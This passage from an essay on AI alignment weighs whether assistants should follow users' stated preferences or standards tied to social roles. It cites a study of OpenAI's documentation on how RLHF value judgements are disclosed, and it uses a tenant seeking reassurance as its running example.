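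One reason to keep preferences as the target is that people usually know more about their own lives than a developer does. The tenant may want to stay on good terms with the landlord for reasons no annotator could guess, and so prefer a friendly conversation to a formal letter. Respecting people's judgement can also be a reason to follow their preferences when they choose badly. An adult at a party is entitled to eat the chips, and a host should hide the bowl for the guest's own good only if the host is right about what the guest wants.

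Correcting people's preferences could also replace the user's values with the designer's. The designer has to decide which annotators to remove, which choices are admissible or how to break ties, and outsiders may never learn about those decisions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) studied OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They found that value judgements are deeply embedded in OpenAI's systems and therefore hard to scrutinise, and that companies do not disclose enough about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the results.

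Standards for social roles face the same worry. Someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and the participants' answers may be as sensitive to wording as anyone else's. In practice, both approaches need people's choices and statements as evidence, and they differ mainly over what should happen when an informed person wants something the standard forbids. If the tenant already knows the law is on their side and asks only for reassurance, an assistant that follows preferences would give it, while one that follows a legal adviser's standards might still mention the deadline for making a claim.
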